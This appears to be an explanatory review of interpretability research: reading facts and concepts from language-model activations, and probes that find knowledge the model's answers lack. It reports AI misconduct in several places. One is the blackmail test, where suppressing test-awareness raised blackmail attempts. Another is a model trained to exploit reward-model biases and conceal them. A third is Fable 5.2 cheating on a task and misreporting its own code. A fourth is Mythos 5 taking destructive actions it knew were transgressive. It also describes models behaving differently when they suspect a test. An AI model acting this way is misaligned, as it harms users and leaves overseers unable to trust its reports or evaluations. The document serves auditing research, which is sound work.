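For the Merkel prompt, a description might say that the text concerns a German chancellor and that the name of a language should come next. It might also wrongly say that the text mentions Helmut Kohl. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) illustrates two common failures with a sentence about the 54th Directors Guild of America Awards. One description says only that an award ceremony took place, and another gives the wrong date or host.

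### How far can one trust the descriptions?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions on five tasks where they had some idea of what an activation should contain. During training, the descriptions became more informative on all five tasks for all three models. Some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% for Opus 4.6 on a classification task.

The researchers also tested whether the wording of the descriptions carried hidden information. If it did, paraphrasing a description, shuffling its passages or translating it into French should have ruined the reconstruction, but these changes did little harm.

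False details were a bigger problem, appearing in the descriptions at a substantial rate that stayed about the same throughout training. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Statements about the general theme were more reliable than names, quotations and other details. A statement was also more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring tokens. Deleting true statements damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular statement was true.

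In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that further training made descriptions of activations in Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models more useful for predicting behaviour, but also added more unsupported details. Chen's alternative models the whole range of activations that fit a description, instead of a single best guess. This slowed the growth in unsupported details without losing the gains in usefulness.

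The reconstruction score can't prevent such errors because it measures a description as a whole. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tested this by reversing individual statements in the descriptions, and concluded that a publicly released verbaliser passes the reconstruction test by getting the gist right. In an artificial setting where the researchers knew every fact, jointly trained pairs consistently developed false wording that the reconstruction depended on.

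False wording of this kind could pass a translation test. Suppose the verbaliser writes "mentions Helmut Kohl" whenever a text is about any German chancellor, and the reconstructor learns to interpret the phrase that way. The phrase would improve the reconstruction just as much after translation into French, but it would mislead a human reader.

### Unspoken suspicion of a test

So far, Anthropic has mainly used the method to audit models before release. A safety test is informative only if the model behaves as it would in real use, but recent models sometimes write in their reasoning that a scenario looks like a test. They might also represent this internally without writing it.

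To look for such cases in Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had the verbaliser describe the activation at each one. Another model judged whether any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test, and it agreed with human judgements 97% of the time. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports such descriptions in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions during coding, although Claude never voiced suspicion in that test. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and below 1% in ordinary conversations from users who had allowed Anthropic to train on their data.

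The researchers couldn't check these figures against what the model believed, but they could change things that ought to affect its suspicion that it was being tested. Adding a direction for "this is a test" to the activations raised the measured rate on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate. Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged in every case, though several of the differences were within noise.

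These results are better for comparing conditions than for establishing any single percentage, because one positive description out of 50 is enough to flag a transcript. If the tokens were independent, 26% of transcripts would be flagged even if only about 0.6% of descriptions were positive. The method can also miss suspicion. In a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, it found less suspicion than the model openly expressed, probably because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response.

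It is also somewhat unclear what counts as suspicion. One of the descriptions marked as aware was that the text was "Consistent with swebench task format", but a model can recognise a familiar kind of problem without concluding that somebody is testing it.

### An audit with a planted motive

Anthropic also tried the method on a model organism, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. Its training text included documents about a fictitious Oxford paper listing 52 biases of the reward models that developers use to grade responses during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. An automated auditor, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to discover what the odd behaviours had in common.

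Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with a natural language autoencoder and in less than 3% without one. Sparse autoencoders did not help. They had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias. Both tools were trained on general text that did not include the planted documents.

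The autoencoder's success depended on its layer and on which training data the auditor could search. An autoencoder trained two-thirds of the way up the model mentioned particular biases but not reward models. When the auditor could search only the pretraining text, the autoencoder gave no advantage, because a search for "reward model" found the planted documents almost at once. When the auditor could also search the data from later training, it mostly searched that data instead, and the autoencoder still helped.

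The verbaliser, however, began as a copy of the altered model, so its own weights also contained information from the fictitious paper. Given an activation about unexpected chocolate, it could have supplied "known reward model bias" from those weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbaliser can infer more than an activation contains. This might not matter to an auditor who wants to know what is in the weights, because the information was there either way, but it matters a great deal for the claim that the model's activations represented the motive while it was writing the recipe.

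### Words the model is ready to say

In July 2026, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) announced a method that uses no verbaliser and so has less room for invention. The underlying paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, starts from the logit lens and inserts a matrix J for each layer:

scores = U · norm(J x)

The researchers calculate how a small change to a vector at that layer affects the final vectors at the same and all later positions, then average the result over 1,000 texts. This average Jacobian, J, is like the W of a relation decoder but isn't specific to one relation. The "J-lens" uses J to rank the words that a vector makes the model more likely to say, now or later. The J-space consists of the vectors that can be built from a few of the lens's word directions.

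The J-lens can reveal a concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it shows "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest of the vector unchanged, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with an unspoken middle step, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in Haiku 4.5.

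Replacing the "France" direction with the "China" direction could change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent, so the model seems to use the same direction to recall several kinds of fact. Swaps were less reliable for other subjects. Across countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps worked, and 101 worked at double strength.

The J-lens also showed signs of the planted objective in the model organism. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among its top 25 words even on requests like "What is 17 times 23?", but never for a version without the objective. The plain logit lens showed neither word. The researchers knew which words to count, but an outside auditor would have to notice them among ordinary entries such as "chat" and "assistant".

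In the blackmail test, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while Sonnet 4.5 was still reading the scenario. Removing the directions for these and similar words reduced how often the model called the scenario a test, from 71% to 3%. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs before the removal and in 13 runs after it.

The J-space accounts for at most about 10% of the variation in activations, and the model can use information outside it that the lens doesn't show. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage whose lines were roughly equal in width, it broke its own lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Numbers did appear when the researchers asked how long the lines were. An auditor who saw no numbers in the first case would have wrongly concluded that the model was not tracking line length.

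A word can also appear without affecting the task the model is doing. "Spanish" appeared whenever the model read a Spanish passage. Swapping it for "French" changed the model's answer about which language the passage was in, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish.

Some factual recall doesn't seem to need the J-space. Suppressing the ten most active word directions at each position hardly affected Sonnet 4.5's scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. But its scores on TriviaQA, where it has to produce the answer itself, fell well below those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. The lens also works only for concepts that fit in one token, and many names don't. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes a way to score longer candidates.

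### Checking a reading

One way to test a reading is to predict something new from it. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and in one case before the prompt's only obvious hint, a mention of vodka. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language. They then found such examples in the training data.

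Researchers can test whether the model uses what the reading describes by intervening on its activations. Opus 4.6 tends to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", and the descriptions at the end of the first line mention rabbits. The researchers rewrote a description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. The poem changed to match the edit in about half of the attempts.

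A further experiment changed the model's answer using text that did not name the new answer. This addresses the possible objection that adding a vector made from the word "mouse" simply makes the model say "mouse". The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, and adding the resulting difference to the activation, made odd numbers much more common. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

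A method that reads activations also has to do better than a reader who sees only the text. Anyone who reads "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" can suggest "German" without looking inside the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all five of their tasks, so the scores can be used to compare autoencoders but don't show that reading activations was necessary. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses harder material, including English essays by speakers of nine other languages. The task there is to identify the writer's native language, but anyone with the essay can still see the writer's mistakes.

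The surest way to rule out guessing from the text is to change only the activation. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* keeps the same list of candidate concepts and swaps in a different activation, which should change the ranking. The J-lens comparison runs two models on the same prompts, so a method that used only the text would give the same answer for both. The audit with the planted motive could add a similar control by using a verbaliser copied from a version of Haiku 3.5 that was never trained on the fictitious paper. If this verbaliser mentioned reward-model bias when given the altered model's activations but not the original model's, the idea could not have come from its own knowledge of the paper.

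## What would a complete reading of the stored facts still miss?

Even if researchers solved all of these problems and could print every fact in a model's weights without error, the printout would not help with the diamond in the vault, the example Christiano and colleagues used to explain the problem they study. To know whether a sequence of actions will swap the diamond for a fake, the AI has to work it out from the sensors, the machinery and the plan it is considering. No training text described that plan, so the answer can't be among the stored facts.

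### Conclusions that are not in the weights

A complete reading of the stored facts would still miss conclusions that the model draws by combining them with information in the prompt. Suppose a user pastes in the leaflet for a new drug and asks whether it is safe to take with grapefruit juice. According to the leaflet, an enzyme called CYP3A4 breaks the drug down. The model has learned that grapefruit juice blocks this enzyme. Together, these facts suggest that the juice could leave too much of the drug in the user's blood. The model would have to infer this, because neither the leaflet nor the weights contain it.

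A reader with the full list of facts could draw the conclusion too, but would not learn whether the model had drawn it. There are also far more conclusions than facts. Someone who knows the birth years of 1,000 people can work out who is older in 499,500 pairs, and nobody would store all those answers.

If a model writes out its reasoning, people can read the intermediate steps as text. Cases where it combines facts without writing anything are harder, and researchers mostly study them with two-hop questions, where the answer to one lookup is needed for the next. *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (2026) tested about the simplest two-hop question possible. Each prompt gives three birth years, three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, and a question. For example, if Ben was born in 1975 and Dora was born in the same year as Ben, when was Dora born? The model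 doesn't have to recall anything, and guessing among the three years scores 33.3%.

Even with eight billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, no model reliably beat guessing. The largest transformers reached about 50%, but lost most of their advantage when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text. If the best models solved a share p of the questions and guessed on the rest with a one-in-three chance of being right, then p + (1 − p)/3 = 0.5, which means they solved about a quarter of the questions.

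A model's fixed number of layers is one likely difficulty. If the model finds the first answer in layer 20 but looks up the second fact in layer 10, the first answer arrives too late. A model that writes down the first answer can process it again from the bottom layer. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) reports results that fit this explanation, using a method that trains a model to carry intermediate reasoning in its internal states. On two-hop questions whose facts were in the fine-tuning data, the method did about as well as written reasoning and beat the other methods without written reasoning by more than 20%.

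Larger models can answer some two-hop questions unaided. The swap of "spider" for "ant" in Claude Sonnet 4.5 is good evidence, because a stored answer to the question about legs would not have depended on the middle step.

A correct answer alone is weaker evidence. Asked for the mother tongue of the person who was Germany's chancellor in 2015, a model could answer "German" without identifying Merkel. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) also found that the steps need not appear in the expected order. The researchers took questions that GPT-J and Llama 3 answered correctly, copied vectors into a second prompt, and noted the first layer from which the model could name each entity along the way. On four-hop questions in Llama 3, the three intermediate entities became readable at the end of the question in layers 19, 13 and 6 on average, and the final answer in layer 4, which is the reverse of the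 order in which a person would work them out. Part of this may come from the second run, which can itself retrieve facts, but an auditor should not expect to find the steps in order inside the model.

### How much can a model work out silently?

Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measured this by testing 14 models on 43 benchmarks without chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. They compared each model's success on a question with the time a person would need to solve it, using measured times for some questions and estimates from Claude Opus 4.7 for others. A model's time horizon is the human solving time at which its success rate is 50%.

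The horizon for GPT-5.5, the newest model tested, was about three minutes. Horizons have doubled roughly every year since 2019, although the 95% interval for the doubling time runs from 167 to 691 days. If the trend continues, they will reach about 25 minutes by 2030. Some of the benchmarks test factual recall, so the three-minute figure doesn't measure only inference. It may also be too low, because models trained to reason in writing may do unusually badly when they have to answer immediately.

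Ward and colleagues estimate how much reasoning a model could do out of sight, but they do not claim that current models hide their reasoning. They think three minutes' worth of reasoning might be enough to decide whether to follow an instruction or whether a scenario looks like a test, but probably not to plan a long deception. A complete list of stored facts would not include these decisions.

### What the model makes of its situation

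Those decisions depend on the conversation and on what the model believes about its situation, both of which can change while the weights stay the same. For example, in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the LessWrong user peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat, and the model took a shortcut in 34% of attempts. When peralice added a line to the prompt stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

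A printout of Fable's stored facts would have been identical in both conditions, because the difference came from one sentence in the prompt and what the model did with it. The experiment used only one artificial environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

The same post describes Fable making false statements about work it had just done. On some tasks, its account of a solution gave slightly different numbers from its code, and the differences changed what the solution did. The account was convincing enough that peralice at first suspected the grader of wrongly reporting cheating. Comparing the account with the code was enough to expose the mismatch, which no list of facts from training could have done, because the code didn't exist until Fable wrote it.

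Anthropic has tried to detect from a model's internals whether it is aware of being tested. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a result from the system card, or safety report, for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts from an audit of the model, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readouts linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

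In its assessment of the earlier Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to further a user's goals. Its interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that the actions were transgressive. Almost any large model will have learned that people object when someone deletes their files, so the important question is whether that information is active while the model is deleting them.

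A complete list of a model's stored facts can also leave out its aims. Anthropic trained the altered Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit the biases described in its planted documents. A copy trained only on those documents would have the same facts without the tendency to exploit the biases. To tell the two models apart, an auditor would have to examine how each one uses the facts.

### Skills and other people's beliefs

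A complete list of a model's stored facts might include "12 × 12 = 144" without showing whether the model can multiply 347 by 862. The model can store the first product as a fact, but it almost certainly needs a procedure to work out the second. The same is true of finding a security flaw in a program it has never seen, or writing a persuasive letter. Reading comprehension is also a skill, and Cohen and colleagues' knowledgeless models had it despite storing few facts about named people and places. Anyone worried about a dangerous ability would therefore have to test the model for it directly.

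Claims about what people believe don't fit easily into a subject, a relation and an object, because the object is itself a claim. For example, a model trained on a broad range of text has learned that Ptolemy believed the Sun orbits the Earth. A readout that left out Ptolemy would list (Sun, orbits, Earth) as though the model believed it. Fiction, rumours and abandoned theories could all produce such entries.

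A model can also infer what the current user believes. If someone writes "I'll go on Monday, since the museum is free then", the model may recognise that the user has the wrong day. It might then describe Monday's opening hours accurately without correcting the mistake. Judging whether that answer was misleading requires knowing what the model had inferred about the user, and any record of that inference would be in its activations.

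### How long would it take to read?

Even the facts that belong on the list would be far too many for a person to read. Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* (2024) trained models on artificial collections of facts and estimated how much of that information the models had stored. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. Recording a birthday that could be any day in the past 200 years takes about 16 bits, because there are about 73,000 such days and 2¹⁶ is 65,536.

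"Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3, Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws" reports that models can store at most about two bits of knowledge per parameter. This held even when each parameter was stored as an 8-bit number, so facts used about a quarter of the raw storage. A model with seven billion parameters could therefore hold 14 billion bits, which is more than the paper's estimate for English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

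The number of facts depends on how many bits each one takes. At 40 bits, which is only an assumption for illustration,

14 billion bits ÷ 40 bits per fact = 350 million facts

A person reading one fact per second without stopping would need about 11 years to read all the stored facts. At eight hours a day, 250 days a year, it would take nearly 49 years.

By later estimates, the task is at least as hard. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a figure of about 3.6 bits per parameter from Morris and colleagues, and gives a range of two to four. At 3.6 bits, the same model could hold 630 million facts, which would take about 20 years to read without a break. The paper also cites Lu and colleagues' estimate that memorising every fact in the public database Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. If a model of that size stored two bits per parameter,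 reading its facts at the same pace would take nearly 1,600 years. These figures are based on capacity, and a real model may hold fewer facts because its training text may not repeat each one often enough and it has other things to learn.

Sampling the list at random would rarely help. Suppose 1,000 of the 350 million entries concern something an auditor ought to know about. A random sample of 10,000 entries would have about a 3% chance of including any of them.

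Software could go through every entry, but it would need a rule for what to flag. It could flag entries that contradict an encyclopaedia, although this wouldn't help with facts that people don't already have. Another AI model could look for suspicious entries, but someone would then have to trust how that model classifies them. In practice, a person would query the store and would have to know what to ask, which would be even harder if the fact depended on a concept people lack.

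### Why a list can't show that a model lied

Suppose the model tells the user with the leaflet that grapefruit juice is fine, and an auditor then finds in the store an entry for the fact that the juice blocks CYP3A4. That entry alone doesn't show that the model lied.

The auditor first has to establish what the model asserted and in what role. If the user asked for an example of bad medical advice to use in a class, or for a scene with a careless pharmacist, the model wasn't giving its own advice. The conversation shows this, but the stored entry doesn't, because it is the same in each case.

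Even a sincere-looking assertion doesn't show which information the model used. It may have had both facts and failed to combine them, as most of the models did with the birth years. It may never have retrieved the fact about the juice, since a model can recall a fact in one format and miss it in another. Or it may have relied on a document in the conversation that described the juice as harmless. To argue that the model lied, the auditor would need evidence that it had drawn the right conclusion and was using it, for example to plan around the danger elsewhere, while telling the user the opposite.

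### What a partial store could settle

Despite these limits, even an incomplete readable store would be useful, because many disputes are about a single fact. If a company told a regulator that it had removed a person's home address from a model, finding the address in the weights would refute the claim, even if the model didn't produce it when asked. If a model answers "I don't know" and the store contains the answer, an auditor can rule out that the model never learned the fact, which leaves failed retrieval and withholding as the possible explanations.

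Finding nothing is less informative, but it still counts for something. Suppose a readout finds 80% of the facts a model has and never invents any, and the auditor thinks it equally likely that the model has a particular fact or lacks it. If the readout finds nothing, the chance that the model has the fact falls to

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 17%

This assumes that the reading is no more likely to miss the fact the auditor wants than any other fact. If training a model to keep a secret also made the secret harder to read, the auditor should be much less reassured.

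## Do a model's internal states show more knowledge than its answers?

Nobody can yet list everything a model has stored, but researchers can test the more modest claim that a model's activations contain right answers its outputs lack. They usually do this by comparing the model's accuracy with that of a probe on its activations. *Cognitive Dissonance*, a talk about a 2023 paper by Liu, Casper and colleagues, gives a typical example in which the model answers about 70% of questions correctly and the probe about 75%. The talk questions whether this means the model knows the truth about the extra 5% and outputs something false anyway. The two scores alone can't show that, because they don't show which questions the model and the probe answer differently. The probe could correct the model on 15% of the questions and go wrong on another 10% that the model got right.

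### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, proposed a measure that works the same way for outputs and activations. It requires a question, a set of plausible answers, and some way of scoring each answer. Pair every right answer with every wrong one. The model's knowledge of the question is then

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher ÷ all pairs

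Here is an example with invented scores for the capital of Australia, which has one right answer and four wrong ones:

| Answer | Probability that the model outputs it | Score from a probe |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Melbourne | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Canberra (right) | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Perth | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Brisbane | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The output-based score ranks Canberra above Perth and Brisbane but below Sydney and Melbourne, so K = 2/4 = 0.5. The probe ranks Canberra above all four, so K = 4/4 = 1. Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge if some score based on activations gives a clearly higher average K than every score based on outputs. This definition doesn't depend on the reason for the difference, so a model can have hidden knowledge without concealing anything.

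They tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and had another language model grade them. They used the model's outputs to score each answer in three ways: the probability that the model produces the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model outputs "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. To score answers from the model's activations, they trained a linear probe on questions whose subjects and objects didn't appear in the test.

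The probe gave a higher K than the best output score for every model and every type of question. On average, its K was 40% higher (for example, 0.7 instead of 0.5). The gap was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and only 14% for Llama. A smaller experiment on Qwen3-32B found a gap of 12.5%.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same code. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. The list contained two right answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer scored higher in three of the pairs when scored by the probability of producing it, in five with the "True" question, and in all eight with the probe. "Volvo Buses", the answer in the dataset, never appeared in Gemma's 1,000 samples.

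In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one although the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% on a stricter count, which also required that no other right answer had appeared and that the missing one had a probability below 1%. The probe is unlikely to have been repeating the model's own preferences in these cases. Its positive training examples were right answers that the model gave by default, so a probe that had only learned how readily the model produces an answer would have ranked the missing ones near the bottom.

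However, the researchers had to add the missing answers to the list. The probe can identify "Volvo Buses" as correct when someone supplies it, but it can't generate the name.

### A verdict lost at a threshold

A model also computes scores for words it does not output, and these scores can contain most of the information a probe finds. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli showed this with Qwen3-0.6B, a 600-million-parameter model, in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026). They gave the model a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. The others differed from a valid conclusion by one change of meaning, such as a negation or two swapped nouns.

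The model answered YES to all 1,200, so it was right exactly half the time. A probe on the model's activations reached an AUC of 0.96, even though Villuri and colleagues tested it only on logical structures that were not in its training data. The AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

The logit margin is the model's raw score for YES minus its raw score for NO. Without any training, the margin separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.89. The model outputs YES whenever the margin is above zero, and it was above zero every time. On average, the margin was 4.6 standard deviations too high.

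The researchers fixed this by subtracting about 2.93 from every margin. A valid conclusion with a margin of 3.5 then scores 0.57 and an invalid one with a margin of 2.4 scores −0.53, so the model gets both right. This raised accuracy from 50% to 81% on logical structures that the researchers had not used to choose the number. Using the median margin as the threshold worked equally well and required no labelled examples, only the knowledge that half the conclusions were valid.

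Four worked examples in the prompt had a similar effect, bringing the average margin close to zero and accuracy to 82%. Letting the model reason in writing raised accuracy to 90%, more than a better threshold could achieve. The researchers also varied the wording, answer labels and order of options for five models. Across 90 of these combinations, accuracy depended strongly on how far the average margin was from zero, while the ranking of the conclusions changed much less.

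Villuri and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a model's answers might contain no information about the right verdict:

| Case | Logit margin | Probe on activations | What could recover the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | Separates right from wrong | Separates right from wrong | A better threshold or a better prompt |
| Concealed | Near chance | Separates right from wrong | Access to the activations |
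| Absent | Near chance | Near chance | Nothing, because there is no verdict to read |

"Concealed" here means only that the activations contain the verdict in a direction that the model's final step does not use. This can happen without any training to withhold the verdict. "Absent" is slightly too strong, since a linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form.

The 0.6B model was mostly miscalibrated, but there was also a smaller amount of concealed knowledge, which accounts for the difference between the margin's score of 0.89 and the probe's 0.96. In the 4B and 8B models, the probe's lead shrank to about 0.01 but did not disappear. The 4B model got 82 of the 1,200 items wrong, and a probe gave the right verdict on 63% of those.

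In a second task, the 0.6B model read a series of moves on a grid and judged a statement about the final position. With four to six moves, the margin scored 0.54 and the probe 0.58, so the model had apparently not worked out the position. This shows that the method can also give a negative result. With two or three moves, the margin scored 0.59 and the probe 0.70, so more than half of the probe's advantage over guessing was missing from the margin. The shorter version is therefore a better example of concealed information than the logic task.

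### Does this carry over to stored facts?

A logic puzzle contains all the information needed to solve it, but to name the capital of Australia, a model must retrieve the answer from its weights. Villuri and colleagues used only artificial tasks and models of up to eight billion parameters.

A threshold error also can't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found. K, like the AUC of the margin, measures only ranking. Subtracting the same number from every city's score leaves Sydney ahead of Canberra, so K remains 0.5. Their probe also did better than their "True" score, which is closely related to the YES–NO margin.

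The logic result is still a reason to look harder for the missing facts in the outputs. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on labelled examples but used the output scores as they were. They also asked each question in only one way and didn't let the model reason before answering.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found that how a question is asked makes a big difference even for much larger models. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it after reading the article text leading up to it, with or without a question about it added at the end. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions without that text. Two asked for the object and two asked for the subject, which is harder because of the reversal curse.

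GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without reasoning, they failed to recall 25% to 33%. This standard is demanding, because missing any one of the four questions about a fact counted as failing to recall it. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that the models could not recall without it. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may draw out some knowledge that seems accessible only through a model's internals. The same might be true of some of the knowledge that looks hidden in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, although those models were much smaller.

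There is also evidence of hidden knowledge for questions with numerical answers. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) trained a simple linear model to estimate economic statistics from a language model's activations. With only a few dozen labelled examples, its estimates were often better than the language model's written answers, especially for less common statistics. This held for language models with one to 70 billion parameters, including one that reasons before answering. The linear model sometimes beat the written answers even without labelled examples of the statistic in question, so it can't just have learned each statistic's typical size from examples. However, a written answer is only one sample from the language model's outputs and may not reflect all the knowledge they contain.

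### Which output score to compare with

The size of the gap depends on which output score the activations are compared with. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, Llama's gap would have been considerably larger without the "True" score. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Correctness Is a Direction* that models have more information about right answers than their outputs use. They recorded the activations about 70% of the way through the network for each right and wrong answer to 50 labelled questions. The average difference between the activations for right and wrong answers gave them a direction. To answer a new multiple-choice question, they chose the option whose activations pointed furthest in that direction.

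On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 48% to 80%. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, it raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 29% to 80%.

The lower figure in each pair depends on how the researchers scored the model's outputs. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) describes the two usual formats. In cloze scoring, the researcher adds one option at a time to the question, leaving out the others, and measures the probability the model assigns to that option's words. In lettered scoring, the prompt lists all the options as A, B, C and so on, and the letter to which the model assigns the highest probability counts as its answer.

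Armstrong and colleagues compared their direction with cloze scoring, which can give a right answer a low score because it contains a rare word or an unusual phrase. With lettered options, the model can compare the answers and only has to output one letter. Some of the 32-percentage-point improvement for Qwen2.5-7B may therefore be due to the weakness of cloze scoring. Comparing the direction with lettered scoring would help show how much.

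The direction did not help in choosing among answers that a model had written itself. Armstrong and colleagues had a model write five answers to each of a set of trivia questions, then used the direction to pick one. Accuracy was 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answer. They attributed this result to the different format of the written answers.

The large gain on TruthfulQA is harder to interpret. The model may have learned that a popular misconception is false but still repeat it because it is a probable continuation. Or 50 labelled examples may be enough to learn the typical wording of the benchmark's true answers. In the three smallest models, a direction learned from science questions raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by only 5 to 13 points, so most of the gain depended on examples from TruthfulQA.

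Lettered scoring can go wrong too. When Villuri and colleagues replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03 for one order of the options. The model had separated valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly but attached the wrong letter to each. Changing the threshold could not fix this, but swapping the letters would. Researchers should therefore test the outputs with several formats and option orders before concluding that only the activations contain the answer.

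### A model's own activations and another model's

A probe might also predict a model's errors just by recognising difficult questions. If so, any competent model's activations should predict those errors about as well as the model's own. Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B. They recorded each model's activations at the end of a question, before it answered, and trained probes on them to predict whether one particular model would answer correctly. For example, they compared how well Gemma's and Llama's activations predicted Gemma's success.

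On the full test sets, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions, so a sign in Llama's activations that Llama will fail usually predicts that Gemma will fail too. Ashuach and colleagues therefore trained the probes on all the questions and scored them a second time on only those that one model got right and the other got wrong.

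On those factual questions, each model's own activations predicted its success better than any other model's did, in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The advantage was small, closing about 5% of the gap to a perfect AUC. It was near zero in the early layers and began to grow at around layers 10 to 15, where the model may be retrieving the relevant facts. On mathematics problems there was no advantage, even when the models disagreed. Another model can judge how hard an equation is from the equation itself, but it can't tell from a question about an obscure author whether Gemma memorised the answer.

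The absolute scores on the disputed questions were low. In a comparison that also included the larger Qwen3-32B, the reported figures for Gemma on trivia questions work out to an AUC of about 0.53 from its own activations and 0.50 from the best other model's, averaged over layers. At the best layers they were about 0.56 and 0.48. The selection of questions also favours a model's own activations. If Llama's activations contain information about Llama's success, that information is misleading about Gemma's, because on these questions Llama succeeds exactly where Gemma fails. The result is good evidence that models have some information about their own success that other models lack, but it probably exaggerates how useful that information is.

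A probe may also be unable to tell a true answer from a false one. Cheang, Chan and colleagues conclude in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2026) that internal states mainly reflect whether a model has recalled something. A model that answers "Sydney" because it has learned a strong link between Australia and Sydney may have much the same activations as one that correctly answers "Canberra". Errors that don't come from such a link are easier to detect. A probe for recall could therefore help show that a model was guessing, but it would often miss a false claim the model had learned.

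### The feeling of knowing

People can often tell whether they know an answer before it comes to mind. Psychologists call this a feeling of knowing. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* for a model's yes-or-no judgement about whether it can answer a question correctly. They don't assume that the model feels anything.

They looked for this judgement with causal tracing, the method Meng and colleagues had used for facts, but measured when the model's yes-or-no judgement returned. In Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the strongest effect came about two thirds of the way through the network. Meng and colleagues had found the strongest effect for facts about one third of the way through GPT-2 XL.

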